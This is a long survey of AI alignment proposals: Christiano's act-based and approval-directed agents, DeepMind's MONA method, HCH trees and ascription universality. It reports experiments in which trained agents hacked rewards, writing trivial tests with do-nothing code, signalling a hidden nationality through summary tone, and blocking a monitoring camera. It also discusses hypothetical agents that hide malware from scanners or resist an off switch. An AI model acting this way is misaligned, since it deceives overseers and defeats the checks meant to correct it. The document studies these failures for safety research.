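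Suppose Hugh wants to move a meeting to Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An imitation learner sends the email he would have dictated. An approval-directed agent compares possible emails and sends the one he would rate highest. A narrow value learner infers both of his wishes and looks for an email that satisfies them, perhaps correcting a wrong date. Unlike these three, an agent pursuing Hugh's long-term welfare might cancel the meeting because it had calculated that he would be happier in another job.

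### Short-term preferences, before and after reflection

Christiano used chess to show how many preferences can bear on a single act. A player choosing a move may think castling looks best, but he may also want to keep his bishop, win the game, earn respect for his research team and live a fulfilling life. He could even have preferences about each step of the thinking that produces the move. Act-based agents work with the narrower of these preferences, though Christiano admitted he did not know exactly what made a preference narrow, or at what scale mistakes become harmless.

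He later made clear that he meant short-term preferences *on reflection*: what somebody would want to happen next if he had a long time to think about it. A comment on Wei Dai's *list of resolved confusions about ida*, which clears up misunderstandings of Christiano's work, illustrates this with the game-playing program AlphaZero. Loosely speaking, its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests at a glance, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching through a great many continuations. A reply gives the ideal as a probability,

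P(win | move),

the chance of winning the game if the program makes that move. So a short-term preference can take the distant future into account. One reader worried that an agent serving short-term preferences would give people sweets and junk food, which they enjoy but avoid for the sake of their health. Christiano answered that he ranks events in the near future largely by what they lead to.

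According to Wei Dai, "act-based agent" used to mean a simpler system that tries to do the kind of thing a human would do. An agent that instead predicts what its user would want after reflection is more useful, but its actions are less closely tied to anything the user has said. If Hugh reaches for the off switch, such an agent might predict that he would leave it running if he thought for longer. Wei Dai warns in his list that an agent can correctly learn that its user wants to be able to correct it and still resist correction, because it has wrongly predicted what he would prefer on reflection.

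Christiano accepted this because people often cannot tell whether they are in control of a situation, so "keep me in control" has to refer to what they would conclude if they understood it. He expected a well-calibrated agent that overruled its user to be right on average. That is not very reassuring for an off switch, which people need most when the agent is wrong. Wei Dai also suspected that the vague term let Christiano rely on very narrow preferences when arguing that these agents were safe, and on much broader ones when arguing that they could compete. Christiano replied that he had intended the narrow learners as a step in training more capable systems, but conceded that he had once used "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably.

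### A genie that predicts its orders

Act-based agents are similar to Bostrom's genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that both get their short-term objectives from a person, but the genie asks for them while the act-based agent predicts them. He showed how to convert a genie into an act-based agent. Whenever the genie would consult its user, the converted version does so only with a small probability, and otherwise predicts the user's answer and acts on it. If the predictions are accurate, the converted version should be as safe as the original genie.

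In return, the user has far fewer questions to answer. Christiano thought a genie would be impractical without this reduction, because people would want AI help with the genie's harder questions, and those AIs would need instructions too. If each decision took ten consultations and each of those took ten more, the third level would involve 1,000 consultations.

Yudkowsky thought the predictions would have to be much more accurate than Christiano supposed. In one of his examples, a person giving orders says something important in one round out of 100. A predictor that always guesses he will stay silent is right 99% of the time, but it always misses the remark, which could be catastrophic. Choosing guesses at random according to their probabilities would fix this, but Yudkowsky also worried that small errors could add up over a million predicted rounds. He thought it would be easier to build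 a cautious genie that could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of its long-term effects on society. Christiano doubted that a genie could avoid doing harm without predicting what its user would call harm.

### How rough a model of people is enough

Christiano's main argument for act-based agents was that they could misunderstand people quite badly and still be safe. Even a very vague model of Hugh predicts that he would not approve of being killed, would not order it and does not want it. Christiano thought the same was true of manipulating Hugh or taking control away from him. He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences inside a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations. A system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask Hugh what to do and avoid manipulating him, and his answers will gradually improve its interpretation.

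Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might generalise wrongly from people's behaviour. It might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but use a different notion of utility from theirs. That rule could fit everyday cases and still predict, in an unfamiliar one, that Hugh would approve of something that kills him. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a row of ten barrels that a person can look into and the machine cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the machine predicts "red" again, which is a reasonable guess from the data even though the person can easily see that it is wrong.

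Christiano was unimpressed. He expected a capable predictor to notice the problem, or at least to be uncertain, because a prediction that Hugh would endorse his own death would look absurd to any human. He conceded that the error might seem obvious only because humans are good at predicting other humans. His argument is strongest for death, since so much of what people do is evidence that they want to avoid it. It is weaker for a research plan with a flaw that an expert would need weeks to find, because the expert's eventual verdict is hard to predict from ordinary behaviour.

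Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, agreed that an act close to a good human act will probably also be good, as long as the system chooses from the things people normally do. But he objected that a system searching for the best-scoring act can choose one outside that range. Christiano also discussed this weakness in his defence of maximisation. When Yudkowsky made a similar point, Christiano answered that a system that only predicts instructions has no reason to look for ones that fool its predictor. He agreed that something might go wrong if plans were chosen because they got past a check on what people would object to, but said this should never happen.

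This reply works better for imitation learners than for approval-directed agents, which do search for the highest rating. Christiano acknowledged that using approval instead of imitation might raise more concerns, depending on the design.

### MONA: approval without credit for later steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested a version of this idea on trained agents. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents.

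Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. MONA is aimed at *multi-step* reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and neither is enough alone. In situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where r is the reward for one step, E is the average over what may happen next and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judgement made at the time:

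rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps look useful to the overseer. The overseer can take as long as necessary, and could even commission a research project, but must not base the estimate on what happened after the agent acted. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its individual responses is already quite similar to this.

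A theorem in the paper states which incentives MONA removes. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that counts towards the choice of action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all later situations and their rewards all count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent gains nothing now by preparing a trick for later, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

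Farquhar and colleagues also proved that MONA can improve on imitation. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well an expert would do if he took over afterwards. A perfectly trained MONA agent will then do at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose a better action than he would have. It may therefore outperform the person whose judgement trained it, although that judgement still limits how far ahead it can plan.

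The theorem is about incentives, so it does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent could still take the first step of a hack because that step happened to look good, or keep bad habits from earlier training. A longer horizon also does not always mean a higher reward. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

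### Three environments

The experiments used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, and changed only how far back credit for a reward could go. Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

In the first, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned a reward for passing them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. This resembles research in which overseers rely on an AI system to help define success. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on good-quality hidden tests.

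The loan experiment had the model summarise an invented application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3). The MONA agent scored about that much, but the ordinary agent scored more by signalling nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

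The agent hid nationality when a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. It also did so in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and *rewarded* such mentions, so the penalty may not be the reason. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can put both in. If the honest route took 10 moves and the hack took 20, the honest route would earn 0.90 and the hack 1.80. Ordinary training credits the blocking move with the extra reward that follows. Under MONA, that move has to earn approval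 by itself, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it.

In the data DeepMind released for this environment, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. MONA also eliminated reward hacking in an agent that always hacked at the start of its training, so it can undo the behavior as well as keep agents from discovering it.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

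The Camera Dropbox agent had an unusually good overseer, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced this overseer with a learned one. One simple model predicted the probability of intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two.

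| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from DeepMind's released data, and only the last row is a new training result. That result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. The best run had 1,536 training steps, about 1/650 as many as the original experiments, and most settings were tried only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

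### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which is difficult if a single step is an entire research proposal.

The agent also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Developers could reward an action partly for its results a few steps later, which tended to make the Camera Dropbox agent more capable but also more likely to hack its reward. The researchers did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, whose faults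 they thought people could still detect and correct.

The protection also weakens as approval comes to depend on outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer predicts how he would finish the task himself and approves an action only if it would help him. At the other end, he waits to see how everything turns out and rewards the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. An intermediate version failed in the loan experiment, where approval for each summary depended on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The agent learned to convey nationality to that model through the summary's tone. Consulting a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer might approve the summary without knowing why.

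### Safeguards in an agent that acts

MONA partly keeps one of the oracle's safeguards, the separation between episodes. It doesn't reward an action for what happens later, but the agent can still use the effects of its earlier actions. For example, a box stays where the agent pushed it, and the loan agent bases its decision on a summary it wrote earlier.

Unlike an oracle, an act-based agent can do more than answer questions, and it is not confined. Farquhar and colleagues imagine developers training an agent to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware. If the developers add a scanner for malicious code and train the agent against it in the ordinary way, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to learn this unless compression looks useful to the overseer. But it can still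 send emails, so the developers depend on the overseer to recognise a harmful one.

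## HCH: an idealised tree of people answering questions

An approval-directed agent is limited by the judgement of whoever rates its actions, so a very capable agent needs a very wise overseer. In December 2014 Christiano suggested that the agent could help its overseer judge better, a process he called approval-directed bootstrapping. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly cleverer than himself. With that agent's help he can supervise a cleverer one, and so on, until the agent is limited by the available technology rather than by the overseer's judgement.

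Suppose Arthur, the agent, proposes an action. The action's rating is the one Hugh, the overseer, would give if someone asked him about it instead of letting Arthur carry it out. While Hugh decides, he can ask Arthur questions. Arthur's answers are also actions, so Hugh could rate them too, again with Arthur's help. In principle, this defines an endless series of overseers before Arthur has done anything.

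In practice, the real Hugh rates only occasional cases, chosen at random, and Arthur learns from them to predict his ratings. Arthur is little help at first, but its advice improves as it sees more ratings. Better advice improves Hugh's next ratings, and Arthur then learns from those.

### Asking at random

Christiano explained the random asking more fully in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. Like the genie he converted into an act-based agent, the system acts on predictions of what a person would say. It actually asks someone only when a biased coin comes up heads, say, 0.001% of the time. A system that made a million decisions a day would ask about ten times. If the predictor is strong, any failure is either a bad prediction or a mistake that human oversight would also have made.

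The coin serves much the same purpose as the erasure in Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai describes Christiano's method as a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating humans. In both designs, the system cannot predict which cases will be used for training. Training continues for as long as the system is in use, so the system can adapt when the questions change, although it might behave badly while adapting.

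How close the two designs are depends on what Hugh sees. Wei Dai lets the person who supplies the correct answer read the question, but the oracle's output must not influence that answer. This condition holds if Hugh writes his own answer without seeing the system's, and a program compares the two. It fails if Hugh rates a proposal that Arthur has written, because the proposal may sway him. It also fails if Hugh consults Arthur while answering, since Arthur's advice then affects the answer Arthur has to predict. Hubinger's entry in the oracle contest had the same weakness.

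Whether training would exploit this depends partly on the training method. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined a method that scrambles all of a system's parameters whenever the system fails and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds. After enough rounds, the surviving system would be one that arranges its own future successes. The commenter later agreed that gradient descent does not work like this, and Christiano replied that most algorithms in common use roughly optimise the reward within each episode. Hubinger still thought that training might produce a system that looks beyond the current episode, if such systems are simpler or easier to find.

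Even if oversight takes little of Hugh's time, he still has to oversee work that is too complex for him to reason about unaided. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a research project summary that the Future of Life Institute published in 2023, Christiano identifies this as a separate problem.

### A person who can consult himself

In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal version of the assisted overseer in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he republished in 2018. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would with the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for the title, and Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea of a recursive acronym.

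In symbols,

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH),

where H(Q, M) is the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult M. HCH appears on both sides, so the equation does not say where the consulting stops. A version with a fixed number of levels does:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q), and HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁).

At level 0, Hugh answers alone.

Suppose there are four levels below the Hugh at the top, and everybody above the bottom level asks 10 subquestions. The number of people taking part is

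1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111.

Each person sees only one question and the answers to any subquestions they ask. Nine out of ten are at the bottom of the tree and consult nobody. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied ways of dividing up hard thinking, gives each worker 15 minutes. Together, the people in the tree would then do about 2,800 hours of work, well over a year of full-time work for one person.

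This assumes that answers arrive instantly. Otherwise, all the work done below the top Hugh in the tree would have to fit into his 15 minutes. With real workers, Ought preferred to pause the clock during each consultation and have a different person continue from the notes, because a worker who waited for the answer would have extra time to think.

A reader of Christiano's post asked how the process ends. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, so does every copy of him, and nobody does any work. Another reader answered that Hugh should handle what he can and split the rest into simpler questions. He can note how many times the original question has already been split, and a copy who gets stuck can send back a message saying so.

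### An alignment question, two levels down

Suppose the Hugh at the top receives a plan for training a coding assistant, with the question "Will this produce a program that cheats on its tests?" He asks three copies of himself:

- How could a program pass these tests without doing the job?
- Would the plan reward a program for doing that?
- Would the people running the training notice?

The copy asked about passing the tests asks whether the program could recognise a test and return a stored answer, and whether it could change the test files. The copy asked about the files sees only a list of permissions, finds that the program can write to the test folder, and answers yes. The copy above him reports that the program could replace the tests with easier ones. The other copies report that the reward is the number of tests passed, and that reviewers read the finished code but never look at the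 test files. The top Hugh concludes that the plan invites cheating and recommends locking the folder.

The copy who checked the permissions did not need to know that his answer was relevant to AI safety. But somebody had to think of asking about the test files. If Hugh would not think of it when he saw the question about passing the tests, giving the same question to 100 copies of him would not help.

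### Versions a machine could run

Nobody can consult exact copies of themselves, so Christiano also defined versions that a machine might run. In HCHᴾ, an algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learner A looks for the answer that a person would rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. In the market version, traders in a prediction market bet on what a person would say after consulting the market, and the system uses the resulting price.

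HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of what the ideal HCH would say. Suppose P thinks Hugh's favourite colour is equally likely to be red or blue. Two exact copies of Hugh would always agree, but two predictions sampled separately from P would disagree half the time. HCHᴾ is therefore more like a team of slightly different Hughs. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict less well than a direct forecast of HCH but to be easier to build.

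None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner, while the other two probably could not match theirs. But max-HCHᴬ searches for highly rated answers at every level, so it has many chances to find ones that Hugh overrates. A Hugh who ignores any answer he can't follow is harder to mislead, but his helpers are less useful to him.

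In another variant, strong HCH, Hugh can ask the same copy follow-up questions and tell other copies how to reach it. In the original version, each copy disappears after giving one answer. Ought explains strong HCH using pointers, which are references to information that a worker can open or pass on unread. A worker couldn't read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, let alone sort it, but he could give two copies a pointer to half of the list each and ask others to merge the results.

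### What HCH is for

Christiano introduced HCH to give a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment". It was the best definition he knew of, although he admitted that it had plenty of problems. An older idea, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had considered all the options. Unlike HCH, it gives no procedure for reaching that result. But defining HCH doesn't settle whether the judgment its procedure produces deserves to be called enlightened.

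One reason for doubt is that an enlightened judgement about a question should at least answer it. A public-spirited Hugh who is asked about tax, and happens to know a cure for some cancer, might decide that the cure matters more and send that back instead, which would be valuable but would not be his judgement about tax.

HCH is also an intermediate alignment scheme, a target for people who build real systems. They assume the ideal tree would be safe, and ask how closely a trained model could approximate it and what that would require.

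Others treat HCH as a model of computation, in which each Hugh performs one small step, and ask which problems it could solve. Ought points out that a tree with pointers can in principle run any computer program, because each person could carry out one step of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. This makes the tree powerful, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use HCH as an alignment scheme, because the tree could also run harmful programs.

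Yudkowsky (2018) made this his main objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another without anyone seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese answers by following rules without understanding the language. If kind and honest clerks carry out the steps of a program that none of them understands, their kindness doesn't affect what the program does.

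Christiano agreed that a system made of good parts is not necessarily good. He argued that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and hoped to combine weak agents in ways that made them more capable without introducing those kinds. So the case for HCH's safety depends on how the people in the tree solve a problem as well as on whether they are decent. If they run a powerful search that they cannot follow, they reintroduce the risk that HCH was meant to avoid.

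### As wise as one person thinking for a very long time?

Supporters of HCH often compare it to one person with an enormous amount of time. Suppose Hugh is choosing where to live and wants to check 10 things about each of 20 neighbourhoods in each of 100 cities. At 15 minutes each, these 20,000 checks would take him about 5,000 hours. A tree of copies of Hugh could do all the checks at once, summarise each neighbourhood, and compare the summaries in pairs until one neighbourhood was left. The comparison to one person works well here because the checks hardly depend on one another and a short summary keeps most of what matters.

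It is much less clear that a tree can learn a difficult subject. A commenter asked Christiano to name the hardest problem he could imagine a tree solving with 10 levels, 10 subquestions per person and one day each. That tree has about 1.1 billion people and does roughly 3 million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that the limit was somewhere around getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

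Yudkowsky proposed a similar test. He asked how a tree of people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening, would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for somebody without calculus to use it in a design, so he expected such a tree to succeed only by running a program its members did not understand. Christiano thought that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each person had only a short time. He offered to settle the matter by experiment, on simpler tasks where the two of them expected different results.

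The tree lacks tacit knowledge. Someone who studies a subject for ten years develops a feel for it that he could not write down in a message, while every Hugh in the tree starts from scratch. This has one advantage. Christiano had worried that a very long period of reflection might change Hugh's values, and nobody in HCH reflects for long. But the conclusions of the whole tree could still end up far from anything Hugh would recognise.

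A popular example of tacit knowledge is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Other mathematicians could check his results, but nobody could imitate his way of finding them. The stories about him may exaggerate. In the most famous one, his colleague G. H. Hardy mentions that he came in taxi number 1729, and Ramanujan replies at once that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Ramanujan had already written this down in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in those early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. If so, the steps could perhaps fit into messages, but people who each saw only one step might still not have known which to try next.

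HCH would be enough for alignment if a very large group of non-experts could match an expert and judge whether an AI system's proposed action was good. This is a weaker claim than saying HCH equals a person with 10,000 years to think, but it still requires that hard questions break down into manageable pieces, an assumption Ought later tested with human participants.

### More than one solution

The equation that defines HCH can have several solutions. Suppose Hugh deals with a hard question by asking HCH the same question and repeating the reply. The equation then holds whether the reply is "yes" or "no". A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* suggested a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer to whatever question he received. Each copy of Hugh in such a tree repeats the message because the copy below did, even though nobody had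 a reason to write it in the first place.

Christiano accepted the objection. Knowing everything about Hugh does not determine what HCH would say unless every chain of questions ends, and Christiano thought somebody would have to rule out bad solutions.

One way to exclude answers supported only by themselves is to fix the number of levels in the tree. HCH₀ is Hugh answering alone. His answers determine those at level 1, which determine those at level 2, and so on. Ought describes a more flexible rule, in which each person receives a budget of consultations and decides how much of it each subquestion may use. This also excludes self-supporting answers. Under either rule, a brainwashing message could still spread if one person in the tree actually wrote it.

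### Errors and persuasive messages

One of Ought's examples is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Hugh might ask three copies to multiply 5019 by 300, by 50 and by 1, then add their results to get 1,761,669. If the copy who multiplies by 50 drops a zero, Hugh gets 1,535,814. He will not notice unless he checks, and each check reduces the work the tree saves him.

Small error rates matter in a large tree. If each of the 11,111 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake, about 11 of them will make one, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 50,000. Some mistakes will be harmless, and people higher up will catch others. Voting also helps. If three people answered every question independently and the majority decided, the chance of even one wrong result would fall to about 3%. But three copies of Hugh answering the same question are not independent, so voting would not correct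 the mistakes that Hugh reliably makes.

Ought suggested keeping all work open to later correction and marking any answer that depends on something that has since changed. It also considered letting people retrieve a record of the entire tree and ask further copies to look for faults in it. But each copy would see only a small part of the record, and finding a fault that is invisible in any single part may be as hard as answering the original question.

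Persuasive messages are harder to deal with than honest mistakes. Suppose somebody near the bottom ignores his question and sends back an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the argument is gripping enough, the copy above will pass it on, whether or not it is sound. If one in 1,000 of the people at the bottom did this, about 10 such messages would be sent up the tree, and the most gripping would be the most likely to reach the top. This can happen without anyone meaning harm, because people are more likely to pass on persuasive messages.

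Defenders of HCH reply that ordinary organisations fail largely because their members want different things, while copies of Hugh share the same aims. Critics answer that even companies of about 20 people with a common purpose have trouble coordinating, often because finding out what somebody else knows or needs takes a lot of work. A careful Hugh would at least watch for suspiciously persuasive messages. But most people probably believe that an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failings, and most of them are probably wrong.

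A technique that Ought calls meta-execution might offer some protection. A person would receive a pointer to a dangerous message rather than its text, and would have copies of themselves examine the message piece by piece, so that nobody read all of it. This could prevent harm from a message that works only when somebody reads the whole thing. It would also make a sound but difficult argument harder to follow.

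### The oracle's safeguards inside the tree

HCH keeps the question-and-answer form throughout the tree, as each person receives a question, may ask others, and sends back an answer. In the original version, the questions are also separate because no copy remembers an earlier one. Strong HCH drops this separation to allow follow-up questions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracle designs could not support at any length. Confinement is optional, and Ought thought it would probably be acceptable for workers to look things up on Google or Wikipedia.

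HCH drops the oracle's narrow channel and limits on subject matter, since a message can be about anything and as long as its writer has time for. Humans still decide how to use the answers, but the decisions are spread across many people. Each person reads an answer before using it, and no one person reads every answer.

An oracle was a single answerer that people isolated because they did not trust it. HCH instead relies on trust in one person, Hugh, and consists of thousands of copies of him who depend on each other's messages. In any system that developers could build, those copies would be a trained model's predictions of Hugh, so people would have to trust the model too.

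## Ascription universality: does the overseer know what the model knows?

An overseer can reward good work only if he recognises it, and a model may know something about its work that he does not. Suppose Hugh trains a model to write original stories, and it copies one from an obscure novel. Hugh may be far better read than the model, but he would have to search every book to be sure of finding the source, whereas the model needed to know only that novel. So he rates the story highly, and training makes copying more likely.

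Christiano used the name "informed oversight" for the task of preventing this. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B who wants to maximise some quantity U and gives the agent's output y a reward B(y). If the agent can't predict any error in B(y) as an estimate of U(y), then by seeking reward it is also doing its best to maximise U. The story-writer can predict an error, because it knows where the story came from. The overseer therefore has to know everything the agent knows that is relevant to the quality of its output, and being cleverer than the agent doesn't guarantee this.

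### What a computation believes

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define a property he called ascription universality. An overseer has this property if, roughly, it knows everything that any computation can reasonably be said to know.

People can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. That fails for a computation that answers dishonestly or does not answer questions at all, so Christiano allowed several ways of ascribing beliefs. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Or if a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, but would have output 0 if that number had been composite, then in a sense it knows that 113,327 is prime.

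These methods can disagree. Someone might interpret the chess program as trying to play like a human, and so ascribe very different beliefs to it. A universal overseer has to compete with every reasonable interpretation. Christiano counted an interpretation as reasonable if the difficult reasoning happens in the program rather than in the ascription. By this standard, a program that prints "yes" in reply to every question does not know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

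### When an overseer dominates a model

It would be too much to ask that the overseer be more accurate than the model about everything, since even learning a true fact can push some beliefs in the wrong direction. Christiano instead asked whom a third party would trust, and the third party could be the system's developers. Write 𝔼 for the developers' expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to the model. The overseer dominates the model, from the developers' point of view, if

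𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. The left side is what the developers expect X to be once they have learned Φ. The right side is what they then expect the overseer's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, nothing the developers could learn about the model's beliefs would give them a reason to depart from the overseer's.

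Suppose a model has produced 1,000 computer designs, and 100 of them contain a working backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. The model assigns a 50% chance of a backdoor to each of 200 designs, including all 100 bad ones, and 0% to the rest. The developers know these totals, but not which designs are which. An uninformed overseer assigns 10% to every design. An informed overseer has followed the model's reasoning and investigated further, so it assigns 100% to the bad designs and 0% to the others.

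| What the developers learn about a design | Chance of a backdoor | Uninformed overseer's average estimate | Informed overseer's average estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The model suspects a backdoor | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| The model suspects nothing | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The uninformed overseer is right on average, but the equation fails once the developers learn what the model suspects. The equation holds for the informed overseer in every row, even though this overseer never agrees with the model about a suspected design. If the developers learn that the model suspects a design but the informed overseer has cleared it, they put the chance of a backdoor at zero. To dominate the model completely, the overseer would have to pass the same test for every other quantity.

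No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considered a family of overseers, A[C], in which the overseer gets more resources when the computation C is more complex. In the practical version, A[C] can also inspect C, for instance by looking at a neural network's internal activity during training. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every computation C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs.

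Such an overseer would solve the problem of the copied story. If it rewards each action with its honest estimate of the action's value, and the developers trust that estimate over anything the agent believes, then they must expect the action with the higher reward to be better.

Ascription universality covers only what the agent knows at the time. An agent might behave well until it sees that somebody has factored a certain enormous number, without knowing during training that it will misbehave. A network might also store the results of an earlier search for ways to deceive people but no longer contain anything that looks like a belief about deception. The overseer would then have to understand the whole training process, not just the finished network.

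The definition also depends heavily on who is trusting the overseer. The overseer has to know every fact the developers know, but a commenter pointed out that no overseer could know a random number a developer has just thought of. Developers who know too little might instead trust an overseer whose arguments are persuasive but wrong. Christiano regarded this dependence as a flaw and hoped somebody would find a better definition.

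### Could HCH be universal?

Christiano argues that HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, might be universal. He begins with a program that searches for a rule that fits some training data and then applies that rule to new questions. People have reason to trust the rule because it has worked. To dominate the program, HCH has to arrive at whatever the rule implies.

This is easiest if the rule works by deduction, perhaps from the rules of poker and the premise that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The people in HCH can follow the deductions, see that the premises predict the training data well, and conclude that the premises are probably true. They can then draw the same conclusions as the rule about a new game.

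The problem is harder if the rule simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation arguably contains a lot of knowledge about them, but only in terms of atoms. HCH would need a "bridging" hypothesis that translates descriptions of atoms into descriptions of people, and could test this hypothesis against what it already knows about Alice and Bob. Christiano hoped that finding the translation would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

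Christiano's hardest example is a rule that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. It chooses the numbers that maximise a mathematical quantity within certain limits, then reads the forecast from one entry. The rows correspond to facts about the world, but nothing in the table shows which facts. Christiano did not expect every good strategy to have a clean, understandable argument for it, and even where one exists, it might be much longer than the strategy. He thought a careful reasoner could probably still work out what the rows meant, because the right interpretation would explain both the limits on the numbers and the success of the forecasts. But he called this "pretty speculative". He worried much more about opaque methods that simply work than about AI systems that design other AI systems, because a designer has reasons for trusting its design and the overseer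 can learn them.

Protecting the people in the tree from harmful messages creates another difficulty. Christiano did not think HCH would be universal if its members could receive any possible message, because strange messages can make people behave badly. But restricting the messages prevents people from using skills that require seeing a lot of material at once, so the restricted tree no longer knows everything its developers know. He also suggested having HCH check records of its own work for harmful reasoning three times and accept the majority result, but a vote among copies of the same person does not correct the mistakes they share.

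A commenter objected to reading beliefs from behaviour because the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and errors. Christiano's approach doesn't require choosing a single interpretation. An addition program could even count as having beliefs about which sums please God, and those beliefs would do no harm because nobody has any reason to trust them. But Christiano never defined which interpretations are reasonable, so nobody could prove that HCH meets the condition.

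### Eliciting latent knowledge

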